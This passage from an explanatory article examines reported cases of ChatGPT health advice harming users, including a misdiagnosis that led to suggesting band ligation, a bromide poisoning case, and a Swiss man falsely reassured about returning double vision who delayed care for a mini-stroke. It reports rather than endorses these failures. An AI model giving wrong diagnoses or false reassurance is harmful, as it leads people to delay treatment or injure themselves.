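Elastic band ligation is a real treatment, though the suggestion sounds absurd in the short version because readers imagine an ordinary rubber band. Doctors use it for internal hemorrhoids when medicines and other simple measures have failed, according to an article in The Hospitalist. The treatment creates a scar that reduces the blood supply. A doctor places the band inside the rectum, where there is little feeling. The skin around the anus is very sensitive, which would explain the pain.

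The chatbot's main mistake was therefore the diagnosis, which a doctor who examined the man would have been unlikely to get wrong in the same way. Vice does not report whether ChatGPT told him to carry out the procedure at home or only named it, which affects how much the chatbot is to blame. Even a correct description of a surgical procedure can be dangerous if someone with a different condition tries it on himself with thread.

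### What single cases can show

A case report can establish that something is possible. Before August 2025, few doctors with a paranoid patient and a strange chloride reading would have thought to ask about ChatGPT, and now some will. The bromide report also reminds doctors of a disease that most have never seen. In the early 20th century, many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, and it may have contributed to as many as 8 percent of psychiatric admissions.

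Cases can't show how often such things happen. With 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about their health, a rate of one serious injury per million people would mean 40 injured people every day, and journals would publish almost none of their stories. Two published cases are compatible with that rate, and with one many times higher or lower. Journals and newspapers also prefer strange cases to duller ones about false reassurance, which is probably a more common danger than bromide, given how often chatbots underrated emergencies in the Mount Sinai study. In another of Vice's examples, ChatGPT told a Swiss man whose double vision came back after heart surgery that such effects usually improve on their own. He waited a day before he got help for what turned out to be a transient ischemic attack, or mini-stroke.

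It is also hard to tell from one case what would have happened without the chatbot. The man who ate bromide already had an extremely restrictive diet, distilled his own water and was looking for a way to avoid chloride. He might have found bromide through a search engine or given up. Researchers can estimate a chatbot's effect only by comparing people who use one with similar people who don't, as the Oxford team did.

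The two patient cases don't support the headline either, though they seem to provide the examples of real injury that the MIT study lacked. In the accounts by the treating doctors and by Vice, neither man had a doctor's advice to weigh against ChatGPT's before he acted.
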